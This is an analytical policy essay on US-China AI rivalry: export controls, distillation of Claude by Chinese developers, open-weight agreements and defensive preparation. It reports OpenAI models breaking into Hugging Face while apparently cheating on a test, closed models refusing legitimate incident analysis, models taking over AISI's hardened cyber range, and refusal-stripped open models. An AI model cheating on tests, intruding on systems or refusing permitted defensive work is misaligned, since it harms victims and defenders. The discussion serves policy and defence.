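The Singapore company Megaspeed supplied Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American investigators suspect it of diverting chips to China as well, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, so officials had reason for concern roughly two years before the new rule.

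The rule still has gaps. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. It also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users, and BIS may struggle to tell from outside whether a company is using rented chips for recommendations or for training. A company could also rent smaller amounts of computing from several unconnected data centres, which would be a poor way to train one large model but would work for separate experiments.

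The rule may not survive in court either. BIS now says its 2023 rules already forbade some of these rentals, contrary to its earlier advice. It had supported a bill to extend export controls to remote access. WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed new powers from Congress. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but BIS acted before the bill became law.

### How many months a shortage costs

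The effect of a shortage depends on how quickly better methods make up for it. Suppose a developer can afford a fixed amount of training compute, and its algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so that each operation achieves three times as much as it did a year earlier. If controls halve the compute, the developer has to wait until its methods are twice as efficient as they would otherwise have needed to be:

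3^t = 2, so t = ln 2 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.63 years, or 7.6 months.

If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the delay is ln 2 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 0.39 years, or 4.6 months. The same formula gives the delay for larger cuts:

| Compute left after the controls | Efficiency grows threefold a year | Efficiency grows sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
| A quarter | 15.1 months | 9.3 months |
| One-twentieth | 32.7 months | 20.1 months |

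The sixfold column also describes a developer whose efficiency triples and whose compute budget doubles each year. A single cut in compute delays such a developer by a fixed time. The delay would grow each year only if the developer kept losing a larger share of the compute it could otherwise have had.

Halving a Chinese developer's compute would therefore add roughly five to eight months to the present lag, about doubling it. The delay would be valuable to a government that needs time to prepare. But the calculation assumes that the shortage does not slow the search for better methods, which also requires chips. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year after the cut instead of threefold, the developer would need nearly two years to reach a level it would have reached in one without the cut.

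The last row uses Liang Wenfeng's estimate that China has 5% of America's computing power, which gives a delay of 20 to 33 months. That is consistent with his claim that China was two years behind, but the best open models have recently trailed by only three to eight months. Liang's figure covers a whole country, and one company can concentrate its chips on one model, so the shortage for a single training run may be much smaller. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad and learn from American models.

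### Learning from another model's answers

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains another model on the answers. Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful, because the second model can learn how to work through a problem. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's closed model against its terms of service. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it says Chinese companies got access through resellers that ran thousands of fake accounts.

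In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of obtaining more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of them. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security.

Anthropic published much larger numbers in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It named seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five:

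| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals are misleading because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek sent more than three times as many requests a day over the shorter period Anthropic counted. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, so not every exchange became training data.

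On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI backed the accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It named six companies and called distillation the core of their strategy. The Chinese embassy called the accusation a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

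At least one claim in the advisory is careless and cannot be right as written. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek published R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

### How much of China's progress it explains

Nobody has published an independent measurement of how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify it either. The number of exchanges shows how hard a company tried to distill a model but does not measure how much its own model improved.

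If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens of answers, the total would be about 300 billion tokens. A model like Kimi K3 might train on 32 trillion, over a hundred times as many, so distillation on this scale could not replace the main stage of training, which uses most of the chips. It could still matter a great deal in the later stages, when developers use much less data to teach a model to reason, write software and act as an agent. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant improvements with fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

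GLM-5.3 is the most worrying case for open releases. Anthropic says that before the release, Z.ai built security exercises and had another American laboratory's best model solve them. Distillation could explain part of GLM-5.3's jump in cyber ability. But Z.ai also had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks, and outsiders cannot separate the two effects.

Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?* reports that some American researchers, including the OpenAI executive Dean Ball, think distillation may have helped Chinese companies earlier but isn't the main reason for their recent advances. Ball's opinion carries some weight because his employer is one of the companies complaining about distillation. Distillation probably shortens the lag, particularly for skills such as coding, but the agencies' claim that it is the "core" goes beyond the published evidence. A better test would be whether Chinese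 models fall further behind after American companies make distillation harder.

### Countermeasures and sanctions

Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that behave alike, blocks requests that resemble distillation, and makes some suspicious users prove their identity. Claude also now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes copied answers less useful for training. The American agencies recommend that companies share warning signs with each other and subtly change the answers they send to suspected distillers. But legitimate customers who are wrongly suspected could then get worse answers without knowing it.

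These defences have had some effect. According to Anthropic, Z.ai gave up on extracting cyber skills from Claude Fable 5 and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival's model because their safeguards were weaker. Distillers blocked by one company can move to another, so the closed laboratories have good reason to cooperate. The laboratories will still find it hard to stop the sale of old conversations. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have been buying records of other people's chats from legitimate accounts.

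The US government has also discussed punishing the developers. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put no company on the list over distillation. Z.ai was already on it for other reasons and, if Anthropic's account is right, distilled Claude anyway.

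Calling distillation theft is also legally doubtful. Hindustan Times quotes specialists who think a model's answers probably don't count as intellectual property the way a book does. An American company could sue for breach of its terms of service, but it would need to prove who was behind the resellers' accounts. Nvidia, Microsoft and the other signatories of the July open letter accepted targeted legal action against unlawful distillation but opposed sweeping limits on the technique.

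### Whether the delay is worth its price

Controls can encourage the releases they are supposed to delay. The remote-access rule probably gives Chinese companies more reason to publish weights and let foreign hosts serve their customers. If Moonshot rents a large data centre in Malaysia to sell K3 there, the data centre needs a licence. But if a Malaysian company downloads K3 and runs it for Malaysian customers, it does not seem to be providing computing power to Moonshot, so the rule probably doesn't apply.

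The controls also guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. If their chips become good enough, the United States will lose most of its influence over Chinese AI training. Restrictions on chipmaking machines make this harder, and even a sceptical article in Just Security says they still impose meaningful costs and delays. But those restrictions depend on allies, since companies in the Netherlands and Japan make some of the most important machines.

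The harm to cooperation is harder to estimate. China's foreign ministry threatened "necessary measures" over the November rule, which it said violated understandings between the two governments, according to VOA. The rule came out days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Trump suggested that the Commerce Department might have delayed restricting Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, so diplomacy may already have weakened enforcement.

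Defences against distillation offer the most benefit relative to their drawbacks. A company can protect its own service without anyone's permission, and doing so gives China less reason to retaliate than a sanction would. Limits on large training clusters are also defensible, since they could add months to China's lag. Sanctions over distillation are harder to justify, because they would anger Beijing without making Claude's answers harder to copy.

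### Weights that are already public

Chip controls can make a published model more expensive to run for millions of users in China, but they don't disable copies of it. Eight B300s are enough to run K3, and their combined TPP of 432,000 is less than 4% of the remote-access threshold. A Chinese hacking group could rent them abroad without triggering the rule, unless other Chinese customers had already brought the data centre close to the threshold.

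Defences against distillation don't help once a model is public. Someone who downloads K3 gets whatever it learned from Claude and can train another model on K3's answers without opening an account. American companies do this too. Tom's Hardware, citing the South China Morning Post, says the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

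The November rule also formally removed the Biden administration's unenforced export control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This doesn't affect open releases because they were already exempt from the control.

Published weights can help a developer get around the limits on computing power, because someone else has already done the most compute-intensive training. A cluster just under the remote-access threshold could perform about 6.5 × 10^23 operations in a month. That is 3% of what the largest known Chinese training runs used, but plenty for fine-tuning a finished model. American open releases have the same effect. Moonshot can download Amazon's Ergo and improve it without buying or renting the chips that Amazon used to train it.

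## Seeking agreement between rival governments

Chip controls and defences against distillation may delay the next Chinese model, but only the Chinese government can stop a Chinese company from publishing it. A single developer can make a capability available to everyone by publishing a model that has it, so a strict law in one country does little while developers elsewhere remain free to publish. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica, who cites this as a reason not to restrict American developers and asks, "What's the alternative?" One alternative is an agreement between the American and Chinese governments.

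Rival governments would have little existing agreement to build on. Özcan and colleagues found no international consensus on open weights. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI without treating the most capable models separately, and neither the United States nor Britain signed.

### A game between two governments

In a simple example, two governments each decide whether to let their companies publish a model with a dangerous skill. The payoffs are invented, and each government gets zero if nobody publishes. A government whose companies publish gains 3 in customers and influence if its rival's companies also publish, and 5 if they don't. A government that holds back while its rival publishes loses 2, because its companies lose users. If either side publishes, criminals get the skill and both countries suffer equal harm, which is no greater if both sides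 publish.

| Harm to each country | Both publish | Sole publisher | Government that holds back alone | Neither publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 each | 3 | −4 | 0 each |
| 4 | −1 each | 1 | −6 | 0 each |
| 8 | −5 each | −3 | −10 | 0 each |

If its rival is going to publish a model, a government does better to publish its own too, however great the harm. If it held back, it would lose users and still not keep the capability from criminals, who could get it from the rival's model.

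When the harm is 2, both governments prefer open publication to a shared limit, so they have nothing to negotiate. When the harm is 4, both prefer the limit, but each could gain 1 by breaking it. They would need a penalty, such as a tariff, that reliably lowers the violator's payoff by more than 1.

When the harm is 8, neither government wants to break a limit that the other keeps. But each will still publish if it expects the other to. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

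−10(1 − p) > −3p − 5(1 − p), so p > 5/8.

A government would therefore have to be at least 62.5% sure that its rival would cooperate. It would need to be only 25% sure if the harm were 20. So governments should find it easiest to agree on very dangerous models, provided both recognise the danger in time.

The real payoffs are unequal. The strongest American models are closed, so the United States would lose less than China from a limit on publication. If China gained 9 by publishing alone, it would break the limit even if the harm were 8, and Washington would have to offer something in return. The obvious offer is access to chips, but *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington kept chip controls out of its talks with Beijing in September.

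### Where interests meet and clash

Neither government benefits when an open model helps a terrorist group with a virus or helps a gang rob banks. In an essay for The Wire China, the researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper add that a disaster caused by an open model would turn the public in both countries against a technology that both governments want. They cite American press reports, unconfirmed by either government, that misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was on the agenda for the May 2026 summit in Beijing.

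The shared interest is clearer in biology than in cyber security. An engineered disease could spread back to the country that published the model, whereas each government employs hackers and may tolerate some attacks on the other.

The US and Chinese governments fear the same kind of cyberattack, but their dispute over whether a Chinese AI model was involved in an attack in France shows their mistrust. In October 2026, hackers switched refrigerators in about 700 supermarkets into long defrosting cycles and also hit the public blood bank. France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that the Iranians had used a Chinese model without guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times objected in *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*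 that he had offered no public technical evidence, but it also mentioned that China's Ministry of State Security had published its own warning on 28 October about the attack.

The United States and China clash most directly over markets and influence. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee call open-weight publication a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and say China has begun to earn money from it. Open models also help China cope with American chip controls, so Beijing would see a safety standard that happened to exclude Chinese models as another trade restriction, perhaps correctly.

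Military use is less of an obstacle to agreement than it seems, because a limit on publishing models would still let each army use its own country's unpublished ones. Armies could no longer download the other country's best models, but governments would find this limit much easier to accept than a limit on developing AI.

### What outsiders can check

Loke and Casper argue that open weights are an unusually good subject for agreement between two governments that distrust each other, because anyone can download a published model, while inspectors need a country's permission to enter its missile bases. The United States and China both already have testers. CAISI has examined DeepSeek's models, and a leading think tank linked to the Chinese government has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. The two sides can confirm that they are testing the same weights by comparing the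 files' fingerprints.

Tests can prove a breach more easily than they can prove compliance. If American testers get a published model to complete a forbidden attack, Chinese testers can repeat the experiment. But if the Americans fail, a better team might still succeed.

Chance could also cause disputes. Suppose an agreement covers any model that completes a certain attack in at least 20% of attempts, and a model's true rate is 15%. An institute that makes ten attempts will see two or more successes 46% of the time, so two honest institutes would disagree about half the time. With 100 attempts each, they would still disagree about a fifth of the time. An agreement therefore has to specify the threshold, the number of attempts, the software around the model and the amount of extra training.

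Each government would still be unable to see what the other's companies and armed forces have trained but not released. It would also struggle to tell whether a developer ran its tests before publication, or whether a government has privately given the weights to an ally. Outsiders can test a model once it is published, but by then criminals can download it too.

A developer could reduce this problem by publishing its test results and a digital fingerprint of its weights a few weeks before the weights themselves. Outsiders could then check that the released weights matched the fingerprint and repeat the tests. This would expose a false report, but only after the release. Giving the other country's testers early access would work better and carry little commercial risk, since the developer is about to release the weights anyway.

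Tests of a model's biological or cyber skills are harder to share than its weights, because a good test reveals what a government knows, and a developer that has seen the test can train its model to pass. The American cyber test under the June executive order is classified, so officials would be unlikely to share it with Beijing.

### The talks so far

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May to start new talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue that Washington would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities from such talks. Beijing presumably hopes to learn as much about America.

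On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments alert each other to serious AI incidents. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchange as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Later that week the two presidents met in Washington. They agreed on the alert channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On the day the summit began, Hedlin (2026) complained in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that open weights had received "surprisingly little attention".

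On 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not single out open models, but such testing matters most for them.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This agreement appears in no written statement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

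On 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The next day, he announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would cover or when the two sides would negotiate them. None of these reports mentions an agreement on open weights.

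Other disputes have entered the talks. When China protested against the federal ban on DeepSeek, it urged Washington to make full use of the AI dialogue, The Korea Times reported. Complaints about market access could easily take up meetings meant for safety. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the economist Guo Shan says safety talks have probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She thinks Beijing sees infighting in Washington and doesn't know whom to talk to. The presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

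### From a working group to red lines

Loke and Casper propose starting with a technical working group instead of a treaty. Experts from both countries, advised by the leading developers, would meet regularly to compare concerns and methods. If this went well, the group could write shared standards for high-risk open models, and later agree on red lines for both open and closed models.

Agreeing on methods before red lines makes sense, because a red line is useless until both sides measure danger in the same way, but it is slow. Open models have recently matched closed ones within three to eight months, so if a group spent two years on methods, people would already have downloaded models with the capabilities its standards were meant to cover.

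A notice period would be quicker to agree on because neither country would have to give up a release. Each government could promise to warn the other several weeks before its companies published a model above a certain ability, and to share any software flaws the model had found. Z.ai gave some organisations two weeks' warning before it published GLM-5.3.

The first red line should probably concern biology, because that is where the governments have the least reason to want skills to spread. They could forbid publishing any model that, in worst-case testing, gives beginners meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. A line for cyber skills would be harder to draw, since open models already write exploits and defenders want to use those models.

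Beijing could enforce a red line more easily than Washington. China's draft export controls would let officials withhold a licence, whereas an American ban might not survive a First Amendment challenge. Guo notes that Trump also has less room to deliver on promises since his party lost both chambers of Congress in November. But the new majority may be more willing to pass a law. One Democratic representative quoted by VOA wants Congress to pause advanced AI development altogether.

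Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. This could support an agreement as well as serve as an alternative to one. If good models were available below the red line, a country would win fewer customers by publishing one above it, so it would have less reason to break the agreement.

### Countries that depend on open models

An agreement between Washington and Beijing to keep most frontier models closed would disadvantage other countries. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Singapore's Sea-Lion and a model from Abeja, a Japanese company that received government funding, are both built on Alibaba's Qwen. If the strongest new models stayed closed, Japan and Singapore would have to buy access from American or Chinese companies, while the American and Chinese governments and militaries ran the models privately.

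The developing countries that joined the World AI Cooperation Organization might feel especially cheated. Beijing would therefore lose goodwill over a strict limit, which is another reason to keep the limit narrow.

These countries would also gain from a limit on releases. The hackers' attacks on French refrigerators hit supermarkets, and stores in Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Finland and Estonia reported similar attacks. A small country may have few experts to repair its systems when a new model makes attacks easier. It therefore has good reason to accept a ban on the most dangerous releases, though it also has good reason to resist a ban on everything near the frontier.

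The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a possible model for a trade. Most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Many of those countries complain that the nuclear powers have not kept that promise. A similar bargain on AI could guarantee other countries open models below the red line and give their testers a say in where that line is set.

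China and the United States also need some other countries to take part, because developers in France and Abu Dhabi publish models too. If the leading Chinese and American developers stopped publishing, the next-best developer would attract their former users, and its model would eventually cross the same line.

### How an agreement could fail

The most likely failure is an agreement so vague that neither side could be shown to have broken it. Washington and Beijing could announce guardrails without specifying a test or a passing score, and each could keep letting its companies publish models while claiming to comply. The military understanding already has this weakness.

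A specific agreement could collapse after its first disputed case. If Washington claimed that a Chinese model had crossed the agreed line but kept its evidence secret, Beijing would probably respond as it did over the French refrigerators. Washington might then ban Chinese models and Beijing might stop publishing them. That would divide the market, but copies already released would stay in circulation.

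An agreement could also do little good even if every party kept it. A thief could leak a closed model's weights, or a company outside the agreement could publish an equally dangerous model. If governments had put off repairing their hospitals' and banks' computer systems because they trusted the agreement, the release would do more damage than if there had been no agreement.

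## Preparing for a release that cannot be stopped

A government should expect some dangerous capability to become downloadable within months of first appearing in a closed model, whatever the United States and China agree. It can treat those months as warning time, in which it needs to identify the capability, give defenders access to the closed model, fix the weaknesses an attacker would exploit, and watch for the first open-weight model that matches it.

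### Naming the capability and starting the clock

The newest warning comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, which reports that two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. Unlike the network in the earlier 32-step exercise, this one was well configured, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

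AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching. An important Windows protection was also off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The capability to watch for is therefore taking over a small, well-configured network that nobody is guarding. That description is more useful than "can hack any company" because it suggests a remedy, having people ready to respond to alarms. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test does not show a model could evade a capable security team, but told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

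OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, the first to match it would arrive between early January and early April 2027. Someone who learned of the capability from AISI's report would have only one to four months to prepare. AISI measured that lag before open models had repeated this year's largest jumps, so a match may take longer, but defenders should not count on the extra time.

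### Early access for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Most of them build or maintain software that many other organisations rely on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. The best evidence that early access helped comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. That was over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

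The results were much worse for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of patches for only 97, according to Openwall (2026). Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. When the Glasswing project was nearly five months old, Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 of 26,153 findings as fixed, while its dashboard gave 421, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. At about the same time, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits in Anthropic's tests, so the warning period for that skill had ended with less than 2% of the findings fixed.

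That percentage makes the project look worse than it was. Many of the findings were minor or mistaken, and the count leaves out repairs that partners made to their own products. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. But the project is hard to judge from outside. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* objects that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check its claims.

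Companies that repair their own code can work much faster. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic tool used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Early access needs to come with money for maintainers, because a better model only adds to the list of unfixed flaws if nobody has time to write the patches. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes how programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, including one for the widely used program cURL, have closed because of their backlogs.

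Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes letting vetted defenders fine-tune a model too, so they can build tools to detect and block attacks. The company acknowledges that each expansion of access lets in more people who might misuse the model.

### How much stays exposed

Published patching data give a rough idea of how much a government can repair before an open-weight model matches a closed one. Suppose a closed model can exploit a flaw in a program that many companies run, and defenders take 30 days to find and check the flaw. Suppose the developer then takes 14 days to write a patch, which is the average Anthropic reports for serious flaws. Companies still have to install the patch after that.

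Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches covers more than 13,000 organisations and a US government list of flaws that attackers already exploit. CyberScoop gives its median time for fully patching such a flaw as 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. If companies patch half the remaining systems every 43 days, the share still exposed t days after the closed model appears is

0.5^((t − 44)/43).

This gives 28% after four months (122 days) and 7% after seven (213 days).

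But organisations fully repaired only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025. The median therefore probably describes only the flaws that somebody eventually fixed. If the other 74% stay open, the exposed share becomes

1 − 0.26 × (1 − 0.5^((t − 44)/43)),

or 81% after four months and 76% after seven. The table shows how other assumptions change the result.

| Assumption | Exposed after four months | Exposed after seven months |
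|---|---|---|
| Companies eventually patch every system | 28% | 7% |
| The same, but work starts a month late | 46% | 11% |
| The same, but the patch takes 90 days, the usual limit before disclosure | 97% | 22% |
| Companies ever patch only 26% of systems | 81% | 76% |
| The same 26%, patched twice as fast | 76% | 74% |
| Companies ever patch 52%, at the usual speed | 63% | 51% |

The truth probably lies between the first and fourth rows. An organisation may count as not having fully repaired a flaw even if only one of its machines is unpatched, and companies had little time to fix flaws that joined the list late in the year. Companies also seem to patch the easy systems quickly and then slow down. CISO Platform reports that even good security programmes leave 60 to 70% of cases open after a week, whereas a steady 43-day half-life would leave 89% open.

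If many systems would otherwise never get a patch, doubling the number of systems patched helps much more than doubling the speed of patching. A government should therefore look first for the systems that nobody is patching. The calculation covers only flaws that have a patch, but the models that solved Zero Energy devised new techniques. A company needs defenses against those techniques that do not depend on any single patch, such as a second login step, detailed logs and strict limits on what each account can reach.

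### The Hugging Face defence

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on one of its machines. The agent then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses language models to sort alarms, flagged the intrusion.

The security team had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the attacker had done. It first tried closed models through their APIs, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, and says they refused a large part of the work. The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers and used it to reconstruct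 the attack, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. No stolen credentials or attack data left the company's systems.

Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to detect the attack. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the later analysis and does not name the model that detected the attack. The attack came from OpenAI's own models, which were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already stopped them and begun investigating when the two security teams made contact.

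The case shows that a closed model's safeguards can prevent it from helping a defender when help is most needed, and that an open model can do the work instead. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and install such a model before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that anyone who plans to rely on a commercial model should first test it on real attack material.

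Providers can lift safeguards for people they have checked, and Anthropic had announced a programme for this in May, so the incident doesn't show that defenders need open weights. One case also can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers, who can use GLM-5.2 for the same reason. Nobody compared GLM-5.2 with another open model on the same log, so a weaker one might have been enough. Hugging Face also has engineers and chips that a hospital lacks. Its business is hosting open models, so it benefits from the story, though it says the incident is no argument against safeguards on hosted models.

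### Watching for the match and responding to it

Testers can sometimes identify a match before the weights are public. UK AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. That is enough time to warn operators and put extra staff on duty, but not to replace old equipment.

The first match may also be too expensive for most attackers to run, as K3 seems to have been, so a government should keep watching for derivatives that are cheaper to run or have lost their safeguards. Petropoulos and colleagues found thousands of models on Hugging Face whose uploaders had deliberately removed the refusals, including hundreds based on gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues consider the methods for tracking derivatives underdeveloped. Testers can find dangerous derivatives by examining the most popular ones, but they cannot rule out others because they cannot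 see private copies.

If a published model proves more dangerous than expected, testers should confirm the result and privately tell operators which systems it can attack. Defenders should immediately run the model against their own networks, because attackers will target those networks with it too. Once the weights are public, every defender has the access that Anthropic had limited to its partners. Operators who cannot patch a system in time should disconnect it or restrict who can reach it.

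Governments can also ask hosts to delete the model and ask cloud firms to block its use in attacks. These steps make misuse less convenient, but there is no good evidence that they reduce the number of attacks. Copies of the ARTEX hacking program stayed in circulation after its developer withdrew it.

A little more evidence supports incident reporting. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police, advised its users to replace their access tokens, and explained publicly how the attacker had got in, so others could check for the same weakness. But it did not yet know whose model had attacked it, and OpenAI discovered the activity separately. A shared reporting channel might have connected the two companies sooner.

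### Biological harms

The main objection to relying on warning time in biology is that the attacker keeps the advantage however long the warning lasts. A software company can write a patch in two weeks and send it to millions of machines. Even with enormous funding, the first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval, and vaccinating people took longer still. Defenders also have to prepare for many possible diseases because they don't know which one an attacker will use.

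One reply is that an attacker still needs physical materials, so defenders can intervene when the attacker tries to obtain them. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies, which can screen each order by comparing it with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend stricter screening but offer no evidence of how well it works.

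Other evidence on screening is mixed. In 2024, MIT researchers reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their orders for disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft found that toxins redesigned with AI could get past screening software, but that updated versions of the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Screening can therefore improve within the warning period, though an attacker may need only one careless supplier.

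Some defences work against almost any airborne disease, so a country can prepare them without guessing the pathogen. They include better ventilation, stockpiles of good masks and sewage testing for new viruses. But a country cannot refit its hospitals and schools in seven months, so it has to begin years before a model causes alarm.

Developers can also filter biological knowledge out of the training data, though this would help only with future models. Thinking Machines suggests that biological skill may depend more on particular documents than on general reasoning, but calls this an open question.

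These replies give good reasons to prepare for a biological attack, but they do not answer the objection. There would still be a delay between an attack and an effective vaccine, so a government cannot use a promise to prepare to justify publishing a model that gives real help with biological weapons. It has to try to prevent the release of such a model, and prepare in case that fails.

### How governments waste the warning

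Early access often reaches too few defenders. Anthropic's project began with about 50 partners and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. A water company in a small country is unlikely to be among them, so it benefits only if its suppliers find the flaws and it installs their patches. Adding thousands of water companies would make a leak more likely. The firms that supply their control systems and the national agencies that advise them are better candidates for access.

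Old systems often have nobody responsible for repairing them. In March 2017 Microsoft published a patch for the flaw that the WannaCry malware would exploit two months later. England's health service had alerted its hospitals to the patch, but WannaCry still disrupted at least 81 of 236 hospital and other health trusts. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health department had no formal way of checking whether trusts had followed its advice. A government should therefore require each important system to have a named person who is responsible for it and has the authority to replace it or take it offline.

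Officials can also use up the warning period debating whether the danger is real or whether open models are good for the economy. In the timetable, starting a month late raises the share of systems still exposed after four months from 28% to 46%, even if companies eventually patch everything. A government can avoid this delay by deciding in advance which test result will trigger repair funding and early access. It can start replacing unsupported hospital computers before it settles the debate over open weights, because criminals already attack those computers with older tools.
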